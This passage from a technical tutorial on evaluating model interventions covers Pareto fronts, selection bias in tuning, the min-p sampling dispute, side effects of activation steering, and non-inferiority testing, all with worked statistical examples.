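| Highest average for the worst 5% | 1 |

To choose a control strength subject to a floor, the tester writes down the floor before seeing the results, rules out every strength whose results fall below it, and picks the remaining strength with the best score on the target metric. If only strength 0 remains, the tester leaves the intervention off.

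The floor should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, because an estimate just above the floor may be there by chance. Suppose the tail averages in the table have a standard error of 3 points. The lower 95% confidence limit is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, which gives 21.1 at strength 1 and 19.1 at strength 2. Strength 2 now falls below a floor of 20, so the cautious choice is strength 1. A larger test would reduce the standard error and might make strength 2 acceptable again.

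The table also gives no results between the strengths tested. The tail average must drop below 20 somewhere between strengths 2 and 3, but only further tests can show where. Choosing strength 2 or 3 at random for each prompt would give the halfway mean of 77.5, but the worst 5% would average at most the halfway value of 19.5, and probably less, because the worst outputs from both strengths would make up the new tail.

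### Dominance and Pareto fronts

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the table, strength 1 dominates strength 0. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of strengths 1, 2 and 3. Being on the front is a weak reason to choose a strength. Strength 3 is on it because its mean is one point better than strength 2's, even though it is nine points worse in the tail and seven points worse on the non-target score. Adding metrics also makes it easier for a point to avoid being dominated.

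Suppose a second method has strengths 1, 5 and 10, which give means of 71, 74 and 75, tail averages of 21, 29 and 27, and a non-target score of 80 throughout. The two methods' strength scales are unrelated, so the first method's higher mean and tail average at strength 1 don't show that it is better. At an equal mean of 74, the second method has the better tail average, 29 compared with 26, and its strength 5 dominates the first method's strength 1. The two curves overlap only for means between 70 and 75. The first method's results at means of 77 and 78 stay on the joint front, and the tester can't say how the second method would compare there.

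Even two settings of one method may not be comparable. In steering, the same coefficient can make a relatively small change in one layer and a large one in another, because the typical size of the activations differs between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer.

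Methods that need different amounts of compute should also be compared at equal compute. Best-of-8 generates eight outputs per prompt, so a fair comparison gives the other method enough compute for eight outputs. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026), which compares algorithms for sampling from a known probability formula, fixes several amounts of compute and runs every setting of every method at each one.

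In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) wrote that researchers did not agree on the best way to sample text, or even on how to compare the options. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) varied the guidance scale and other settings of several image models and plotted all the results together. As images matched the prompt more closely, they tended to become more realistic but less varied. Among the best trade-offs, older versions of Stable Diffusion gave the most variety and newer ones matched the prompt most closely, so the best model depends on the intended use.

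Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, compare whole curves for guidance. Their method learns a separate guidance strength for each denoising step. Its control is a number that sets how much weight the learning process gives to matching the prompt, which has no equivalent in ordinary guidance. They therefore ignore the numbers on the controls and plot FID against a measure of how well images match the request. For a model that draws a requested category of object, that measure is how often a classifier recognises the category. They also list the point with the lowest FID on each curve. For the model EDM2-S, these were:

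| Method | Setting | FID (lower is better) | Recognised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 1.4 | 5.27 | 88.6% | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| C²FG, a preset schedule | 1.1 | 5.12 | 88.4% | 0.780 | 0.722 |
| Interval guidance | 2.1 | 4.81 | 89.6% | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| Learned schedule | 1.45 | 4.83 | 90.1% | 0.797 | 0.743 |

At these points, interval guidance dominates constant guidance and C²FG on all four measures. Neither interval guidance nor the learned schedule dominates the other, and the gaps between them are small enough that some might reverse with a new set of images. The curves give somewhat stronger support for the learned schedule, which had higher recognition at similar FID over much, but not all, of the tested range. None of these measures counts ruined images.

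### Why the best setting looks better than it is

Trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error of 1 point. Some measurements come out high and some low, and the tester reports the highest. On average it is 1.54 points above the true value. The excess grows with the number of settings:

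| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best, in points | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and two of an old one gives the new method an unfair advantage of about 1.3 points.

The bias is smaller when the tester runs all the settings on the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts raises every score and does not affect which setting scores highest. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The bias also shrinks if one setting really is much better than the rest, because that setting would have scored highest anyway.

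This bias is larger for tail measures because their standard errors are larger. If four strengths were equally good and the standard error were 3 points, the best tail average would look about 3 points too high. This bias could explain part of the apparent gain from 20 to 26 in the first table.

Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another prevents the selection from inflating the score. Rerunning the chosen setting on the same prompts removes the effect of lucky samples, but keeps any advantage the setting got from those particular prompts.

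### The min-p dispute

A dispute about text sampling shows how much these choices can matter. Min-p limits which tokens a language model may draw by multiplying the top token's probability by a base threshold and discarding every token whose probability is below the result. With a base threshold of 0.1, a top token at 80% gives a cut-off of 8%, so a runner-up at 7% is discarded. When the model is less sure and the top token is at only 10%, the cut-off is 1% and many more tokens remain. The older rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 90%.

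Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for one of its few talks. Its results for the small model Mistral 7B on school maths problems include these:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
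| Top-p | 39.4% | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 39.4% | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p scores far higher than top-p at a temperature of 1.5, but that temperature is a poor choice for either rule when the goal is correct answers. At the thresholds the paper recommends, the best score at any temperature is 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for top-p, with a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. A separate search over much higher thresholds reached 44.1% with min-p, the best of 25 settings, but the paper gives no top-p results from that search.

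In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reran the maths test on nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They tried 31 temperatures and six thresholds for each sampler. To give each sampler equal tuning, they picked N of its settings at random, recorded the best score, and averaged over 150 repeats, for every N from 1 to 100. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better on two models.

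The reanalysis also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p, and about ten times as much as plain sampling, in a test judged by a language model. In a study where people rated stories, the paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data, and pooled all its conditions into one statistical test. One of those conditions set top-p to 0.1, which leaves the model almost no choice of words, and people rated the variety among its three stories 2.4 out of 10. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the conditions meant to give varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, and in one after they corrected for the number of tests.

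In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, but kept their main conclusions. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature. They also point to a plot with 20 settings of each rule, in which min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety for Mistral 7B. They ran a second study with human raters, which they say supports min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

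The two sides are partly answering different questions. The large rerun compared maximum accuracy on maths problems, which doesn't measure variety, so it can't settle whether min-p offers more variety at the same quality. It does undermine the claim that min-p is more accurate when every sampler gets the same tuning. The best remaining evidence for min-p is that it does less damage at high temperatures, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly support this.

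The revised paper happens to contain a small test of selection bias. Its best setting for creative writing won 56.5% of comparisons with plain sampling, but 52.9% with a different random seed. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the drop could be chance, but one would expect a drop after picking the highest score from a long list.

By April 2026, Schaeffer (2026) had made the same complaint about p-less sampling, a newer method with no threshold to tune, in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*. The main score for p-less sampling is the area under the curve of accuracy against temperature, from 0.5 to 2. Much of its lead comes from high temperatures, where the other samplers collapse. When its developers tried more thresholds for top-p, the gap on one model narrowed to 0.267 against 0.264. Reducing a curve to one number has the same problem as comparing methods at a single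 operating point, because the choice of temperature range can influence which method wins.

### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

Raj's steering study follows most of the procedure described above. It covers seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj steered each behaviour up and down, which makes 56 combinations. For each one, the method works as follows:

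1. Build the steering vector from one set of examples, and use a second set to choose the layer where steering has the most effect.
2. At that layer, try coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, including 0, and measure accuracy on three general benchmarks.
3. Rule out any coefficient that might cost too much accuracy, and take the one with the largest effect on the behaviour from the rest.
4. Freeze that choice and test it on new examples and new benchmark questions.

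For the third step, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower 95% confidence limit on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at coefficient $\alpha$. With an allowed loss of $\varepsilon$, the coefficient passes if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

The worst result on the three benchmarks therefore determines whether a setting meets the limit. In the final test, a frozen setting had to meet the same limit again and still clearly affect the behaviour.

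| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the examples used for selection and by 12.4 on new ones, so selection bias in the effect on behaviour was negligible. With the 1-point limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit.

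A model can fail the test without having lost more than a point. Suppose steering turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is about half a point, which puts the lower confidence limit about a point below the estimate. This harmless setting would pass a 1-point limit on one benchmark only about half the time, and on all three less often. Raj also warns that the strict limit may reflect statistical caution as much as real damage. Enforcing a 1-point limit requires a much larger test.

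To check that the learned direction mattered, Raj compared the 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The third kind allows a comparison at equal side effects. All three had average effects close to zero.

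The 3-point limit applies only to the three benchmarks, so performance on other tasks can still fall further. Accuracy on school maths problems, for example, fell by about 10 points on average with the limit in place. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

### Prompts that need different strengths

An operating curve averages over prompts, and the prompts may not agree on the best strength. Suppose half of them do best with a weak intervention and half with a strong one:

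| Prompts | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Second half | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| All prompts, mean | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Mean of the worst half | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Switching between strengths 2 and 3 makes half the prompts 20 points better and the other half 20 points worse, and it puts a different group of users in the tail. The curve doesn't show this because the two strengths have the same mean and the same tail. Using strength 1 for the first half of the prompts and strength 3 for the second half would give a mean of 85, well above the mean for any single strength.

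Astolfi and colleagues drew separate fronts for six world regions, using prompts that named an everyday object and a region. Images for Africa and West Asia had worse combinations of realism and variety than those for the other regions. The gaps between regions also widened towards the realistic end of the fronts, so a developer who chose a setting there from one curve pooled across regions would increase a disparity that the curve does not show.

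A tester can look for such differences by plotting a curve for each known group of prompts, or for each prompt if there are enough repeated outputs. Picking the best strength for each prompt from one output per strength is misleading because it repeats the selection bias on a much larger scale. If strength had no effect and outputs on the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best of three strengths for each prompt would appear to gain about 17 points, but new outputs at the chosen strengths would show no gain.

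## Measuring side effects on other qualities

The operating curve in the previous section had one column for non-target scores, but an intervention can change many qualities at once. The tester has to decide which to measure, find prompts that would reveal damage, and work out whether a small measured change could understate the real one.

### Choosing non-target metrics

How an intervention works suggests some of the side effects to measure. Guidance makes images more alike, so a test of guidance needs a measure of variety. Best-of-N can worsen any quality that its proxy reward doesn't measure. Activation steering changes internal values that the model uses for everything it writes, so fluency and relevance to the request are obvious things to check.

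Other metrics should cover the qualities users depend on, even those the intervention isn't expected to affect. For example, a company that steers its customer-service assistant towards a friendlier tone should also check that the assistant still gets refund amounts right.

Even a careful list will miss some effects, so the tester also needs a broad set of metrics. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours while steering one at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest side effect was on initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps), which few testers would have thought to measure. Steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

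A broad set of metrics also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A tester can treat surprising results as provisional and check them on new prompts.

### Prompts that can reveal damage

A test can reveal a side effect only if its prompts give the model a chance to show it. Steering might make a model refuse too readily, but questions about sorting a list would not reveal this, because even an overcautious model answers them. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", faulty code, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of harmful. These prompts make a behaviour possible without asking for it. Before accepting a set, they checked that steering towards a behaviour changed that behaviour's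 score on its prompts.

Side effects are also harder to detect with difficult questions, because a model that already scores poorly can't score much lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that this hid some of the damage to the smaller of their two models.

The test format can also hide damage. Yang and colleagues score general knowledge, language understanding, social bias and truthfulness from the probabilities the model gives to listed answers. The model writes nothing in these tests, so garbled writing cannot lower the scores. Their fluency judge reads at most the first 128 tokens of each response and would miss any deterioration after that.

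A scoring rule can also make a model look damaged when it isn't. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's solutions to school maths problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A steered model that merely presents its answers differently could therefore appear to have become worse at maths. Reading some of the answers newly marked wrong would reveal this.

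### SteerScope's measurements

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a test suite for activation steering. They applied 19 steering methods and four baselines, two based on prompting and two on retraining, to the small models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 target concepts and ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths.

The suite has 15 metrics. One is the target metric, a rating by the language model GPT-4o-mini of how clearly a response expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data. The remaining 11 measure side effects:

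- relevance to the instruction, fluency, and compliance with precise formatting instructions
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and truthfulness
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses

For each metric, Yang and colleagues divide the loss caused by steering by the width of the metric's scale. If $x_0$ is the score without steering, $x_\alpha$ the score at strength $\alpha$, and $s$ the width of the scale, the degradation is

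$$d = \frac{x_0 - x_\alpha}{s}$$

They reverse the sign for metrics where lower is better, such as bias. The width is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. They average $d$ over concepts for each metric, then average the 11 results equally to get a composite. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

The main baseline is a prompt, written by another language model, that tells the model to bring the concept into its answers. On both models, every steering method with a stronger target effect than this prompt also had a larger composite side effect. One such method, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer each token. At its selected strength, it raised the larger model's concept rating by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

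Prompting is therefore on the Pareto front but does not dominate steering. The prompt has only one setting, while steering can produce stronger effects if the developer accepts the damage. Interventions learned by training generally had better trade-offs than vectors computed directly from average activations.

Some weak interventions improved non-target scores. Any small disturbance might have this effect, so Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and measured general knowledge in the smaller model again. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests they depended on the direction. A tester would still have to confirm such a gain on new questions.

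Side effects also depended on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues translated the test into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish using an existing set of matched prompts. They compared average results in these languages with results in English for the 13 methods that had a large enough effect in the smaller model. The table shows five of these methods, with both measures on the scale from 0 to 2.

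| Method | Target gain, English | Target gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The loss of relevance was larger in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods, counting prompting and retraining. In the larger model, it was larger for 14 of 15 methods. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the steering vector, had the same target effect in the other languages but more than twice the loss of relevance. A developer who checked only the target metric would conclude that it worked equally well in those languages. FLAS is one of the two exceptions among the 13 methods, and its loss may have shrunk simply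 because it had less than half its usual effect.

### Composite scores and their weights

A composite score makes methods easy to compare, but it can hide a large loss on one metric, which is the kind of damage that matters most. The composite is 0.05 whether a method loses 5% of the scale on all 11 metrics or 55% on one and none on the others.

Gains can also cancel losses. If steering lowers the rate at which the model answers harmful requests by 20 percentage points and raises the rate at which it refuses harmless ones by the same amount, the two contributions add up to zero, even though users would notice the extra refusals.

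Dividing by the width of the scale also affects the weights. On a truthfulness test with two options per question, a model that falls from 60% to 50%, the score expected from random guessing, has lost all the ability the test detected. Its degradation is only 0.10, which adds less than 0.01 to the composite.

Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depends on equal weights. They drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions, recalculated every composite with each set, and counted how often prompting remained undominated on target effect and composite side effect.

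| Weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| All combinations equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The conclusion holds for almost anyone who cares about most of the 11 qualities, but someone who cares about only one or two might find a steering method that beats prompting on both counts. Randomizing the weights also doesn't test the choice of metrics, because any quality missing from the suite has zero weight in every draw. Reports of a composite score should therefore always include its component scores, and a developer with a firm requirement on one quality should set a separate limit for it.

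### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured side effects one pair of behaviours at a time. In their cross-effect matrix, each row is a behaviour they steered, each column is a behaviour they scored, and each cell gives the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's score. They built separate matrices for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each row, they first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They steered at five evenly spaced strengths, from fully against the behaviour to fully towards it, and drew four responses at each strength for each of 96 prompts. A separate language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope is

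$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\bar\alpha$ its average and $s(\alpha)$ the score of a response, with the sums running over the 20 responses. The average slope over the prompts, multiplied by the width of the range, gives the total change in the score. If the average scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the slope is 0.2 and the total change is 0.8.

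To separate real effects from noise, the researchers then divided each average slope by its standard error, calculated from the variation between prompts, and converted the result to a p-value. Gemma-3-4B had 3,432 cells to test, so an uncorrected 5% threshold would flag about 170 even if steering had no side effects. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. Every cell up to that point counts as significant. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged cells should be false alarms.

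Between 33% and 50% of the cells passed, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the 1-to-4 scale. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or terser, and many other scores changed along with this.

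The matrix can miss two kinds of side effect. Averaging slopes over prompts hides a behaviour that rises on some prompts and falls on others, as with the inputs that steering moves the wrong way. A straight line also cannot detect damage that occurs in both directions. If the scores at the five strengths were 3.0, 3.4, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.0, the slope would be zero although steering either way lowers the score. Ong and colleagues found little curvature, but they checked only cells with significant slopes, which would exclude this example.

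### Forecasting side effects

Filling in one matrix took about 128,000 steered responses, so predicting side effects from the unsteered model would save much work. A common shortcut is to compare the directions of two steering vectors, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

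The researchers' own forecast needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses from each model. It works as follows:

1. Learn a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, a linear formula that estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Learn a linear map $W$ that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place.
3. Pass the steering vector $v_i$ through the map and apply the probe. The result, $\langle Wv_i, r_j\rangle$, is the forecast effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$.

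Forecast rankings of side effects correlated with measured rankings at 0.35 to 0.39 for behaviours whose measured effects the forecast had not used. Plain vector similarity reached 0.14 to 0.28. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.83 to 0.91.

The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Vector similarity did nearly as well here, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast was worse at predicting which effects would be large. The tenth it predicted to be largest contained only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, and listing the behaviours that usually change most under steering worked better.

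A forecast can therefore help a tester decide what to check first, but behaviours it ranks low still need testing. Testing is also needed when a steering vector has low similarity to the model's refusal vector, which some developers take as a sign of safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

### Limiting collateral change with COAST

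Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects by choosing a better route to the same target effect. Their method, COAST, treats the model's features as directions in the space of activations. Let $h$ be the original activation, $x$ the steered one and $d$ the target direction, all scaled to length 1. The developer fixes the amount of steering by requiring $d^\top x = \alpha$, which sets how closely the new activation must line up with the target. Many activations meet this condition, and COAST looks for the one that minimises

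$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\, (x-h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the model uses each direction on a sample of ordinary text, and which directions it uses together. Changes in heavily used directions are therefore penalized more. COAST starts from the result of Slerp, an existing method that rotates the activation straight towards the target. It then improves that result in small steps that keep the length and $\alpha$ fixed.

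This example uses an activation with three directions: the target, one that ordinary text uses heavily (weight 9), and one that it uses lightly (weight 1). The activation starts at (0, 0.60, 0.80) and has to reach 0.60 on the target. The measure of side effects below excludes the change along the target, which is the same for both methods.

| | Heavily used direction | Lightly used direction | Weighted cost | Length of the change |
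|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Slerp | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.155 | 0.20 |
| COAST | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.065 | 0.24 |

COAST more than halves the weighted cost by moving most of the change into the lightly used direction. But the total change outside the target direction grows from 0.20 to 0.24, so COAST would alter a feature that lies along that change more than Slerp would. Nguyen and colleagues show that Slerp minimises the largest change to any single feature, provided the features are at right angles to the target or nearly so. COAST could therefore protect common abilities but harm rare ones, such as using a language that seldom appears in the sample text.

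The researchers tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The target effect was compliance with harmful requests, which made success easy to measure, and the non-target metrics were six benchmarks of 100 questions each. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition at the same target effect. The more demanding comparison is with Slerp, averaged over steering strengths:

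| Model | Target effect, Slerp | Target effect, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

There are too few questions for such small differences to establish an advantage. Slerp does about as well as COAST, so most of COAST's lead over vector addition probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, which both methods do.

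Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their measure of collateral change and accuracy in the Qwen model. They obtained it by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering both increases collateral change and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with steering strength would show a similar correlation. A better check would compare methods that produce equally strong target effects.

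### Why "no significant change" does not establish safety

Many tests of side effects find no significant change. This can mean that the intervention is harmless or that the test was too small to detect the harm.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with an accuracy of 80%, and the steered model answers 500 others. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} = 0.025$$

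or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. If steering really cost 3 points of accuracy, this test would detect the loss only about 22% of the time.

Giving both versions the same questions makes the test more precise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain why: questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the difference. If steering breaks $b$ of $n$ answers and fixes $c$, the loss of accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

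$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose steering breaks 30 of the 500 answers and fixes 20. The net loss is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.41 points. McNemar's test gives p = 0.20, so a report could correctly say that there was no significant change. But the one-sided upper 95% confidence limit on the loss is 2 + 1.645 × 1.41, or 4.3 points.

A change to a model can alter which questions it gets right without altering its accuracy, because new correct answers can offset new errors. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. In 145 comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Some of these differences may come from the variation between runs that occurs even at temperature zero.

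### Setting a tolerated loss

The remedy is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, as Raj's steering study did, and require the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss to fall below it. This threshold is called a non-inferiority margin. In the example above, steering would pass with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies such a rule to compressed programming models. On 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points, the compressed version of a mid-sized model passed easily (p < 0.001). The compressed versions of a smaller and a larger model narrowly missed the 5% threshold (both p = 0.051 after correction for several tests). A conventional test for differences could well have found no significant change in any of the three.

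The number of questions needed depends on the margin $m$ and on the share of answers $p_d$ that switch between right and wrong. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no real loss, Singh's formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

Singh uses the formula to plan equivalence tests, which must exclude a large gain as well as a large loss. An equivalence test planned this way has only about a 60% chance of passing, but the formula is correct for tests that only need to exclude a loss. The table assumes that 10% of answers switch, and compares this case with separate sets of questions at 80% accuracy.

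| Tolerated loss | Same questions for both versions | Separate questions, for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 | 19,800 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 4,950 |
| 3 points | 690 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 250 | 790 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, so researchers may be tempted to choose the margin after seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with a margin set in advance. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, reports that a reviewer suggested its 7-point margin after the results were known, and it labels the analysis exploratory.

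When nobody set a margin beforehand, the tester can report the upper confidence limit and let readers judge. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly reports the smallest margin its data would support.

A statistically significant loss can also be tolerable. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of 10 points. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points.

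A test that requires an intervention to pass on every metric is stricter than it looks. If a harmless intervention has an 80% chance of passing on each of 11 independent metrics, it has only a 9% chance of passing on all of them. Raising the chance of passing on all 11 to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many questions per metric.

Pooling all the questions into one test reduces the number needed, but it can miss damage confined to one ability. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test based on the benchmark with the clearest loss. They compare that loss with the worst result expected by chance across all the benchmarks, which they estimate by simulating a coin flip for each answer that switched. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled test found no significant loss (p = 0.21), while the second test did (p = 0.014).

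### The tail of a non-target metric

A confidence limit on average loss doesn't rule out severe damage to a few outputs. In SteerScope's English test of the smaller model, steering with the difference of average activations lowered fluency by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 2. This drop could occur if 26% of responses became slightly awkward, or if 13% went from fluent to incomprehensible. Yang and colleagues report the average, but the share of responses rated 0 would distinguish these cases.

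The same average covers 500 concepts, so it could hide an intervention that ruins the writing for 20 of them and is harmless for most of the others. A tester can list the concepts with the largest losses and repeat the steering for those concepts on new prompts to check whether the losses were due to chance.

Separate averages can also hide that no single response has all the qualities a user wants. Suppose half the responses express the target concept perfectly but ignore the question, and the other half answer the question without expressing the concept. Both averages are 1 out of 2, which looks like partial success even though every response has failed. Yang and colleagues choose each method's strength using a score that avoids this problem by combining the target concept, relevance and fluency within each response. The score is zero if any of the three is zero.

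Testers can set a tolerated loss for the tail, as they do for the mean. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are incomprehensible without steering, and the developer will accept a rise of half a percentage point. If these failures are random, about 2% of prompts will fail in only one of two runs, even if steering has no effect. The formula then gives a sample size of about 4,900 prompts. For CVaR, testers can resample prompts with the cluster bootstrap, keeping the steered and unsteered responses to each prompt together. They then check that the upper confidence limit on the loss is below the tolerated level.

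## Aiming the intervention at the failures

Most of the interventions so far apply to every output, so many of their breaks and side effects occur in outputs that needed no help. Two approaches aim at the failures instead. One intervenes only where a detector predicts a failure. The other steers every output but gives bad outcomes more weight in the objective.

### The arithmetic of selective intervention

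Suppose 5% of outputs fail, and an intervention fixes 60% of failures and breaks 5% of successes. Among 10,000 outputs, it fixes 300 of the 500 failures and breaks 475 of the 9,500 successes. The failure rate rises from 5% to 6.75%.

Now suppose a detector fires on 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes, and the system intervenes only there. It fixes 240 of the 400 failures it treats and breaks about 48 of the 950 successes, which lowers the failure rate to about 3.1%. In general, with failure rate $f$, fix rate $r$ and break rate $d$, a detector that catches a share $t$ of failures and fires on a share $s$ of successes gives a new failure rate of

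$$f(1 - tr) + (1-f)\,s\,d$$

| Where the system intervenes | Failures treated | Successes treated | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% | 5.00% |
| Everywhere | 100% | 100% | 6.75% |
| On a random 13.5% of outputs | 13.5% | 13.5% | 5.24% |
| Where the detector above fires | 80% | 10% | 3.08% |
| Where a more cautious detector fires | 50% | 2% | 3.60% |
| Where a more eager detector fires | 95% | 40% | 4.05% |
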